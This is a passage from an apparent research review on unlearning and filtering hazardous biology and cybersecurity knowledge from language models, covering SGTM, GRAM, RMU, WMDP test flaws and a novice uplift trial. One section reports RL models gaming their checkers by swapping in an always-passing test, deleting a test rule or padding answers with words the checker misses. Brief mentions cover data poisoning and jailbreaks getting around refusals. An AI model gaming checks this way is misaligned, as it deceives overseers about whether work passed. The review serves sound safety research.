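Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that continued, the method would work better on large models, while filtering may become harder. Researchers studying data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data, have found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow. But the largest model tested for leakage was tiny, and the measured leakage may be too low. Deleting part of a model can make it give unrealistically low probabilities to some words, which exaggerates how much it has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in their leakage measurements.

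### Forgetting biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment had more realistic labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's automatic classifier. Each article got only one label, so a model could still learn some biology from an article labelled as medicine.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The narrow filter removed only articles labelled as biology, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. The broad filter also removed articles labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment.

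The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects. The related subjects are the three extra ones that the broad filter removed.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

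SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. The resulting model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with 4–5% for the filtered models. On general knowledge, it did about as well as an ordinary model trained with about 6% less computation (5% elsewhere in the paper). The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they used the same computation on fewer subjects.

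The broad filter removed only slightly more biology than the narrow one but did far more damage to related subjects. SGTM did less damage than the broad filter but much more than the narrow one. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off because, at any given level of related knowledge during training, its model had less knowledge of biology than the filtered ones. A developer comparing the finished models would still have to decide whether removing a little more biology was worth the extra loss in medicine and chemistry.

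Removing military history and warfare instead produced a similar pattern. The removed biology was also about as hard to restore as it was after filtering, and much harder than after RMU.

A single training run could in principle produce both versions that Li and colleagues proposed, one for approved users and one for the public. With the standard settings, however, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Looser settings reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%. The looser settings therefore made the version for approved users much better at biology but left somewhat more biology in the public version.

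### Larger models and scientific papers

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, GRAM, on subjects closer to real hazards. GRAM adds a separate small module to each layer for each sensitive subject, and the developer can switch these modules on or off after training. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Most of the texts on the first three were scientific papers. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training data, which is probably more realistic than Wikipedia's 3.7% for biology.

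To test incomplete labelling, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training data for a GRAM model with 400 million weights. On unlabelled text, every module was active and could learn. With all four modules switched off after training, the model predicted text on the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered data with the same missing labels matched the ordinary model at 85% of its training. On general text, the figures were 96% for GRAM and 99% for filtering.

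The test behind the 60% figure measures how well a model predicts text. Much of that ability comes from general knowledge of language, especially in small models, so a model may score this high even on a subject that the developer has removed. The test doesn't measure how much the model could help someone with a dangerous task.

With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. The larger the GRAM model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, though Roland and colleagues note that larger GRAM models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. They tested missing labels at only one model size, so their results don't show that GRAM's advantage over filtering when labels are missing holds in larger models.

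### Random and systematic gaps

In the tests with Spanish and with half the labels removed, the researchers chose the missing labels at random, so the labelled texts still represented the whole subject. In the lock example, 30 articles chosen at random would probably include most of the six kinds of lock. A developer who never thought of bicycle locks would label no articles about them, leaving a systematic gap. Absorption would depend on whether the reserved neurons had learned enough from other locks to help predict an article about bicycle locks.

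Real forget sets have systematic gaps because they depend on what experts read or which terms someone searched for. The Wikipedia experiment is some evidence that SGTM can cope with non-random labelling errors. But its forget group contained every article labelled as biology, so it probably didn't leave out whole branches of the subject. Roland and colleagues list content-dependent errors as an open question.

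The most direct test so far concerns behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Models often learn to cheat, and the programs that check for cheating may catch only some kinds. In their method, attempts flagged as cheating update only a removable set of added neurons, while other attempts update both that set and a second set that the model keeps.

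In their main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles and also submitted the test that marked its answers. The checker detected cheating when the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but never when it cheated in other ways, such as deleting one of the test's rules. When the researchers penalised the cheating they detected, the model switched to deleting the rule in about 26% of attempts. With their own method, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts after they deleted the removable neurons, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

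This result is impressive but weak evidence that a method can tolerate missed documents. The model had already learned a cheat that earned the full reward, so training gave it little pressure to learn the kinds of cheating that the checker missed, and those never became common. A text corpus, however, contains the missed documents whatever the model does.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on six simple tasks, and in some of these it did keep using kinds of cheating that the checker missed. Their method still removed nearly all the cheating. They then swapped the kinds that the checker could and couldn't catch. This made little difference in two tasks, but in a third the model cheated about 60% of the time. There, the cheat was adding unnecessary words such as "indeed" or "actually" to an answer, and the outcome depended on which of these words the checker recognised.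 If such a small change in what is missed can decide whether the method works, a developer who doesn't know what a forget set has missed can't count on absorption to make up for it.

Ward and colleagues' largest experiment is closer to training on documents, because a model with 32 billion weights learned from a fixed collection of examples. Only 20% of the cheating examples were labelled. Even when told to cheat, the trained model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. But the researchers again chose the labelled examples at random.

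It is also unclear how much of this success comes from absorption. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights even when they stopped restricting it to those weights, as absorption would predict. Ward and colleagues did not see as clear a separation in their simple tasks, and call their evidence for absorption weak. They warn that the method can fail when what the removable neurons learn from detected cases doesn't apply to undetected ones. This could be a bigger problem for knowledge than for cheating, since facts about one hazard may not help much in predicting text about another.

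### Choosing the hazard before training

These methods require a developer to choose the hazard before most of training. A developer who later discovers an overlooked topic can add a few texts to the forget set and run RMU on the finished model. With SGTM or GRAM, the developer would have to retrain the model or rely on absorption having put the topic in the part of the model set aside for the hazard. Retraining a leading model would be extremely expensive.

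The task may also be harder than the Spanish and Wikipedia experiments suggest. Spanish has many words that never appear in English stories, and biology as a whole has its own vocabulary, but weapons-related biology shares most of its terms with medical research. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

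Roland and colleagues don't yet know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of leading models.

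## Benign knowledge lost along with the hazard

Broad filters and SGTM both made models worse at medicine and chemistry as well as biology. RMU is applied to a finished model, and the benign knowledge lost is mostly in the subjects closest to the hazard. Li and colleagues measured this loss on individual MMLU subjects, and the table gives percentage accuracy before and after RMU.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
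|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored at about the level of guessing in virology, and Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security. Neither lost more than two points on MMLU overall. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and only 266 of them are about virology or computer security. Zephyr-7B answered 64 fewer questions correctly in those two subjects, which lowers its overall score by less than half a point. Even going from all 266 correct to none would lower a model's overall score by less than two points.

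The MMLU questions in these subjects are introductory, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much. This can also happen when the subject being unlearned is harmless. When they made Zephyr-7B unlearn law using a forget set of textbooks, its score on the legal subjects they had targeted fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to preserve, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics lowered the econometrics score much less, from 45.6% to 41.2%.

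The loss also depends on the model and the forget set, and a low WMDP score can come without heavy losses in neighbouring subjects. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, RMU with the WMDP cybersecurity texts reduced Mistral-7B to guessing on the WMDP questions but lowered its MMLU score in computer security only from 66.0% to 64.3%. The same texts left Llama-3-8B at 25.0% in computer security. In biology, RMU with the expert papers lowered Mistral-7B's score in college medicine from 57.8% to 44.3%. The generated textbook lowered it only to 53.6%, while producing the same WMDP score as the expert papers.

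### Searching for gaps in harmless knowledge

Introductory questions can't show what happens to specialist knowledge that is safe but close to the hazard. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to identify 25 categories of WMDP question in biology and 25 in cybersecurity, then write four safe questions for each category, for a total of 100 in each field. The table shows Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy after unlearning biology with five methods. OrthoGrad, the only one not described earlier, removes the part of each forget update that would affect the retain set.

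| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | School and college biology | Safe questions near the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

RMU lowered accuracy by one point on MMLU and three points on school and college biology, but by 51 points on the safe questions near the hazard. In cybersecurity, accuracy on safe questions near the hazard fell from 96% to 46%. A developer who tested only with MMLU or school and college biology would miss most of this damage. SimNPO did the least damage near the hazard in biology, but it also removed the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge.

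When Diamant and colleagues put other safe questions and their answers before each biology question, the RMU model's accuracy fell further, to 25%. The model might therefore answer less accurately in a long conversation about virology than when asked a single question.

The biology results call for some caution because a human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions. The biology questions may also be easier than intended, since Zephyr-7B answered 98% of them correctly before unlearning but only 72% of the school and college questions. If the answer options contained clues, part of the drop in biology accuracy could be because the model became less able to use them.

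Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that appears when a model has to write an answer. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took keywords from 200 texts in the WMDP biology forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. They discarded invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget texts, which left 105 out of 1,000. Another language model then graded Zephyr-7B's answers from 1 to 10. After RMU, MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point, but the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5. No answer had got the lowest grade before RMU, but 45.7% did afterwards, usually because they were incomplete or meaningless.

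The true loss could be greater than it appears from the 45.7% figure, because Ko and colleagues' test counts the loss of anything in the biology papers as intended, including ordinary facts about viruses. They think they had to discard so many questions because those papers contain a lot of harmless text.

The researchers also trained a model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They kept 75 questions from this search, and 98.7% of the unlearned model's answers to them got the lowest grade. The questions were selected because the model failed on them, so this figure doesn't estimate how often users would see such failures. But users might well ask some of these questions. For example, the unlearned model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine.

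An unlearned model can also fail on a harmless question because of other text in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU normally and 29.4% with the WMDP questions added. In one example, the model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced nonsense when the same question followed a short introduction that mentioned biosecurity. Dang and colleagues had found the same weakness with single tokens from the forget set.

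Unlearning sometimes damages knowledge of subjects with no obvious connection to the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia, each with 50 passages on one topic. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 percentage points on questions about the forget passages, 3.6 points on questions about other passages on the same topic, and 2.9 points on questions about passages on different topics. They ran gradient ascent without a retain set, and two other methods did far less damage overall.

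Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before unlearning by comparing the forget set with text the model might handle worse afterward. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best prediction explained about 71% of the variation in relative damage when the forget sets came from a held-out topic. A developer could use such predictions to reject a risky forget set early, though the method has not yet been tried on a hazard domain.

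### Choosing what to protect

Putting neighbouring knowledge such as virology in the retain set can protect it, but can also weaken the removal. Li and colleagues avoided close retain sets with RMU because such texts could reteach the hazard. Using Wikipedia as the retain set, however, gives virology little protection.

It isn't always obvious which texts are close to the forget set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) gives the example of making a model forget Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian of the Renaissance. The texts at risk could be about people directly connected with him or other Italian historians of the period, or they could be questions with similar wording, such as when Donald Trump was born. Earlier research had found that similarly worded questions suffered most, and a retain set chosen only by subject would miss them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) instead measures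 closeness by comparing the model's activations. It found that the retain examples closest to the forget set lost the most, so its method trains on them more often.

For facts about individual people, a retain set of closely related texts seems to help preserve related knowledge. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced those texts with general Wikipedia text, the score for related knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another, while forgetting hardly changed.

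Dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from the knowledge around it because the two share many terms and concepts. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when a training step can't achieve the required forgetting without harming performance on the retain set. In the extreme case, the forget and retain sets are identical, so any change that harms performance on one also harms it on the other. Requiring stronger forgetting also makes the conflict harder to avoid.

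*ConceptGuard* tests unlearning with a retain set very close to the forget set, pairing 2,583 harmful texts with harmless texts about the same 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. The researchers trained models on both kinds of text, then made them unlearn the harmful ones. Each model's score was its helpfulness on harmless requests minus its harmfulness on harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.31 after unlearning with RMU, while a copy that had never trained on the harmful texts scored 0.62.

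RMU's score improved from 0.26 on the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5 to 0.53 on the 32-billion-weight version, so larger models may be better at separating harmful from harmless uses. But the benchmark covers harms such as fraud and disinformation, not catastrophic ones. The harmful and harmless texts also came from different language models, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate.

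*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* protects harmless knowledge more strictly. It runs harmless questions from the same field as the hazard through the model and finds the main directions of the resulting activations at each layer it will change. It then prevents unlearning from affecting anything along those directions:

$$P = I - VV^{\top}, \qquad (\Delta W\,P)\,h = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the span of } V$$

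The columns of V are the protected directions, ΔW is the change that unlearning would make to a layer's weights, h is an activation entering that layer, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by P removes the part of the activation that lies along the protected directions before ΔW is applied. If an activation lies entirely along those directions, unlearning doesn't change the layer's output for it.

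Strict protection of harmless knowledge left much of the hazard in place in some models. One version of the method, which edits the weights in a single step, kept accuracy on the matched harmless questions at 99.6% or higher, but it lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. Granite-4.2-3B's score fell from 38.4% to 31.5%. A second version, which changes the weights through training, cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss on the matched harmless questions. On Gemma, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

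*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) got better results with WMDP's own close retain sets, using them to decide what to remove as well as what to protect. The method breaks the model's activations into features and finds those much more active on the forget papers than on general biology papers. It then trains the model to suppress only those features when it processes the forget papers.

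CRISP reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, and its accuracy in school and college biology only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU left the model at 34.5% on WMDP biology and 67.8% in school and college biology. But Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether the model kept its knowledge of virology, where RMU does some of its worst damage. Diamant and colleagues' results show that a model can keep school and college biology while losing safe specialist knowledge. CRISP also reduced the fluency of the model's writing on biological topics from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, and RMU reduced it further, to 0.56.

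RMU pushes all hazardous activations towards one meaningless target. In *RA²*, Ling and colleagues instead move each one towards the nearest activations typical of the retain set, so that later layers can process it. When a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, their model scored higher than RMU (43.0% compared with 29.4%), but still almost 14 points below its own normal MMLU score.

Repairing the gaps afterwards is difficult too. Ko and colleagues made a model unlearn harmful content by combining gradient ascent on harmful text with ordinary training on harmless text. When they then trained the model on questions it had failed, its answers improved, but the training also brought back harmful content.

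They then added failed questions to the retain set and unlearned the original model again. Among answers about related harmless topics, the share that got the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%. When they repeated the process with newly discovered failures, the share rose to 65.2% and then fell to 27.6%. Each round also left new gaps elsewhere. A developer can't rely on fixing such problems one by one, because protecting some harmless knowledge may shift the damage to other knowledge.

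### Who bears the loss

Much of the lost knowledge is useful to people who work against the hazard. Vaccine researchers need virology, and the WMDP forget set deliberately includes gene-delivery research that has medical uses. Security staff need to understand attacks to recognise and stop them, so a fall in Yi-34B's computer security score from 84% to 46% would make it much less useful to them. Clinicians could get worse answers even to questions unrelated to weapons, as the fall in Mistral-7B's medicine score suggests. They might also paste in a patient's notes or a journal article containing terms that disrupt the model's answer.

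Students would lose help with introductory material found in any textbook. Students and people at small hospitals or companies are also less likely to have an expert colleague to ask, or an institution that can arrange special access to a full model.

When a model produces nonsense, users can tell that something is wrong. A method that keeps the writing fluent could instead leave a model giving plausible but incorrect answers, which a student or a busy clinician might not notice. The experiments tested models rather than people using them at work, so the practical effect of these losses is unknown.

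### Broad and narrow removal

The main argument for broad removal is that nobody can list all the dangerous facts in advance, so a narrow forget set will leave gaps. RMU partly covers these gaps because it tends to affect a whole subject. The possible harm from removing too much is also far smaller than the possible harm from removing too little. A student who can't get an answer from the model can usually open a textbook, while help with a biological weapon could contribute to a pandemic.

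If unlearning removes textbook knowledge, an attacker can still look it up, while everyone else loses the model's help with it every day. Removal does more to stop an inexperienced attacker who needs the model to explain difficult material, but students need those explanations too.

Li and colleagues suggest that unlearning may be more useful for biology than for cybersecurity. They argue that some biological knowledge is mainly offensive, while most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. Their example from biology is the history of biological weapons programmes, which they say a model could lose without much effect on general biology or the development of countermeasures. In cybersecurity, AI that is better at detecting unusual network activity could help a company notice an intruder, but it could also help the intruder look like a normal user.

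That seems right, because defenders can't stop attackers from using other models. If a company's security staff lose access to this knowledge and its attackers do not, the company becomes less safe. In biology, the case for accepting some collateral loss to prevent a pandemic is stronger, but it doesn't justify losing as much ordinary virology as RMU removes. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the most dangerous topics, which would reduce that loss if unlearning could be precise enough.

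### Different access for different users

Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer two versions of a model, the unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users, so that not everyone has to accept the same compromise. OpenAI had already given some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

This would give many defenders back the knowledge that unlearning removes, but the developer would have to check who they are, as banks must with their customers, and what they intend to do. Loose checks could let an attacker through, and strict ones could exclude students, independent security researchers and doctors without a well-known employer. Approval also wouldn't help someone who doesn't realise that their question is close to hazardous knowledge, such as a patient asking about an infection.

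In November 2026, Anthropic used a different arrangement, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two are the same underlying model, with the same knowledge but different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

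Keeping the knowledge in the public model avoids the gaps that unlearning leaves in neighbouring subjects. The safeguards can still block harmless questions, but a developer can adjust them without restoring lost knowledge. In *ConceptGuard*, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained to refuse harmful requests scored 0.43, better than the 0.31 for RMU. The main weakness of this approach is still that a jailbreak might get around the refusals, which the benchmark did not test.

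A developer who publishes a model's weights has less choice, because anyone who runs the model can remove external safeguards. The developer could still publish an unlearned version and keep the full model on its own servers for approved users. But Li and colleagues warn that attackers can restore the removed knowledge if the weights are public, so unlearning might deprive ordinary users of useful knowledge without stopping determined attackers.

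## Testing whether the forget set covered the hazard

Losing harmless knowledge is easier to justify if the model has also lost the hazardous knowledge. The usual evidence that it has is a low WMDP score, but Li and colleagues drew the biology forget set and the test questions from the same papers, so both probably miss the same topics.

### What the shared papers explain

Unlearning probably doesn't lower the score only by removing facts that the papers and the questions share. RMU lowered the biology score as much with 30 random papers as with 600, and 30 papers can't contain the answers to most of the 1,273 questions. On Mistral-7B, though not on Llama-3-8B, RMU also worked about as well with the generated textbooks from *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* as with the expert papers.

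Li and colleagues also tried RMU on ordinary subjects, with forget texts from openly licensed textbooks and existing questions from MMLU. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 27.3% in economics and from 38.8% to 27.0% in physics. RMU can therefore lower a score even when the forget set isn't built from the sources the question writers used.

More seriously, the test may leave out whole topics. A better forget set doesn't solve this if the test questions stay the same.

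### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from the public test because the questions contained sensitive information. Results on these questions are their main evidence that unlearning affects knowledge beyond the public test. They tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after RMU, and both times its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, which fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

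This is useful evidence on whether removing less sensitive knowledge also removes more sensitive knowledge, which is what they were testing. It would be stronger if they had said whether the forget set included the papers behind the withheld questions.

The result is much weaker evidence about coverage, because the withheld questions came from the same writers and process as the public ones. Suppose the developer in the lock example writes 60 questions about four kinds of lock and withholds six that reveal too much. A model that fails those six has lost some sensitive details about the four kinds, but it may still be able to explain how to open a kind the questions didn't cover, such as a bicycle lock.

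The test was also small. If a model answers 31% of 122 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.31\times 0.69}{122}}\approx 0.08$$

or eight percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to detect a large fall, but not to establish that unlearning worked equally well on both groups of questions. Li and colleagues reported the comparison for only one model.

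A large fall on the withheld questions could also result from RMU damaging the model's knowledge of specialist virology in general. In Diamant and colleagues' test, RMU lowered accuracy on safe questions near the hazard by 51 points. Such broad damage might well extend to an overlooked topic in virology, but we have less reason to expect it to reach a topic with different concepts and vocabulary.

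### Questions that a model can guess

Some WMDP questions are easy to guess from the answer options. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% in biology, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model could reach 46% without knowing any biology. Zephyr-7B scored well below that after RMU, at 31%. Perhaps the model never used answer length as a clue, or perhaps unlearning also made it worse at comparing the options.

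EleutherAI made two corrected versions of the test. To make one of them, the researchers gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 50–55% of the time. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868. The training data for at least one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, predates the release of WMDP, so that model had probably not memorized the answers.

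Some of the 405 questions that this correction removed could have tested real knowledge, because a model may rule out an option by knowing that the statement is false. The correction also left some clues in place. EleutherAI's figures imply that Llama 3.3 could still answer about 34% of the remaining 868 questions correctly from the options alone. The filtered models scored about the same when given the questions as well, so clues might explain much of their ten-point margin over guessing. However, Llama 3.3 is far larger and may be better at finding clues.

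The other version hides the options. The model receives only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it considers each of the four answers. Longer answers are less probable simply because they contain more words, so the score adjusts for length:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{\log p(a\mid q)}{L(a)}$$

Here p(a|q) is the probability of answer a after question q, and L(a) is the answer's length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The researchers excluded 197 questions that can't be answered without seeing the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

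Hiding the options prevents the model from comparing them, but also makes the test harder for a model that has the knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, so removing everything it knew could lower its score by only about 11 points.

The choice of questions can change which method appears to work best. The table gives percentage accuracy on the multiple-choice questions for EleutherAI's models.

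| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The strong filter did slightly better on the full test, and the weak filter did slightly better on the 868 questions. (EleutherAI reports slightly different scores for the 868 questions elsewhere, but the ranking is the same.) Differences of about one point could easily be due to chance, so the test can't reliably rank these two filters.

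The ranking of filtering and circuit breaking also depends on the version of the test. Circuit breaking did better on multiple choice, while filtering did better with the options hidden. A likely reason is that circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes hazardous text in the prompt, including the answer options, which makes it harder to use them as clues. A filtered model can still read the options, but without them it has to rely on knowledge it mostly never learned.

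EleutherAI also checked whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions in biology. It trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, after removing any that its term list flagged. Both models improved by only about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the difference between them.

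### Small changes to the test

In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that harmless changes to several unlearning tests could change the results dramatically. For WMDP, they took the MMLU questions that measure what a model keeps after unlearning and replaced one wrong answer in each with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, the model's accuracy on them fell almost to the level of guessing.

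This change revealed damage to harmless knowledge. A change to TOFU, a test about fictional authors, also revealed knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost. Thaker and colleagues combined a question about an author the model should forget with one about an author it should remember. In one example, a model unlearned with a method called ECO answered both correctly, while a model unlearned with another method refused to answer either. Both methods had done well when the researchers asked only about the authors to be remembered.

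ECO uses a classifier to recognise prompts about the forgotten subject and then corrupts them before the model processes them. In the first version of the ECO paper, the researchers trained the WMDP classifier on test questions instead of the forget texts. The testing software put a line naming the subject before every question, and many of the harmless subjects had "college" in their names. The classifier learned to use that word to tell harmless questions from hazardous ones. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

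They also trained their own classifier. Trained on the WMDP forget texts, it recognised the test questions no better than chance, probably because scientific articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Blocking the questions it flagged lowered the biology score to 31.7%, about the same as RMU, while virology accuracy stayed at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. Blocking was much less effective in cybersecurity, where the score fell only to 39.8%.

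The classifier's success in biology shows why withholding a random half of the questions can't measure coverage. Both halves contain the same topics in the same style, so a method can learn to recognise WMDP questions without removing any knowledge from the model.

Thaker and colleagues recommend that tests include withheld questions in new formats, such as short answers, and specify exactly which data a model should unlearn. New formats would help expose methods that fit the test too closely, but they wouldn't reveal a topic missing from the forget set. Tests can list the exact data to unlearn for fictional authors, but not for a hazard domain. Thaker and colleagues would call suppressing a general topic "censorship" or "alignment" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data.

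### Leaving a whole topic out

Testing a model on whole subtopics left out of its forget set would measure coverage more directly, but no such test appears to have been published for a hazard domain.

WMDP's chemistry questions come closest to testing whether forgetting spreads to omitted topics, because the forget set had no chemistry texts. RMU left Zephyr-7B's score on them unchanged, while selective synaptic dampening lowered it from 45.8% to 33.8%. But dampening also badly damaged the model's general knowledge, so a lower score on an omitted topic doesn't always mean that forgetting has spread to it. Chemistry is a separate field, however, and forgetting might spread more easily between two branches of virology.

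In cybersecurity, RMU must have affected many questions whose answers were not in the forget texts, but *SHRED* doesn't report RMU scores separately for questions with and without a matching text.

Other experiments hold out less than a whole topic. Peleg and colleagues train on direct and reversed questions about a set of facts, then test with indirect questions that require several steps of reasoning. They also reserve some of the more distant harmless topics for the test. This measures whether the model still forgets the same facts when asked about them in new ways, and whether unlearning damages more distant knowledge. It doesn't measure whether the model forgets hazardous facts missing from the forget set.

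In two experiments with simple facts, the forget set omitted some facts that the model should have lost. The model also forgot the omitted facts in Patil and colleagues' experiment, but Kim and colleagues found only general damage, so the outcome in biology is hard to predict.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models provide a better test for data filtering, in which the narrower exclusions mostly affected the virus families they removed. A similar test with scientific papers would be harder to run, since one paper can discuss several subtopics and leaving it out could affect them all. It would also have to use topics that somebody had already identified. It could show how far forgetting usually spreads, but not whether forgetting had reached a hazard that nobody thought to test.

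### From test scores to real danger

Even a test that covered every topic would measure only part of what makes a model dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model that has just memorised a fact may do as well on a question as one that understands the subject. Memorisation may be especially common on the biology questions, because many of them came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A multiple-choice score also doesn't show whether a model would give someone useful help.

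*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models helped people in a real laboratory. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, ranging from measuring small amounts of liquid to more advanced virology-related work.

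The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Models of that period had outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but they didn't give novices a clear advantage on these tasks.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

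Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers suggest that novices may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. In one task, the models often gave incorrect information about the materials participants needed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Removing facts from a model would do little to change what people can learn from a video.

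These results don't show that dangerous knowledge in a model is harmless. A trained scientist could use that knowledge better than a novice, and models have improved greatly since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial was easier than a real attempt would be.

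The trial also didn't include an unlearned model, so it can't show how much protection unlearning would provide. To measure that directly, researchers could give one group the original model and another the unlearned version. They would probably need many more than 153 people, because the two groups' results may differ less than those of people with a model and people without one.
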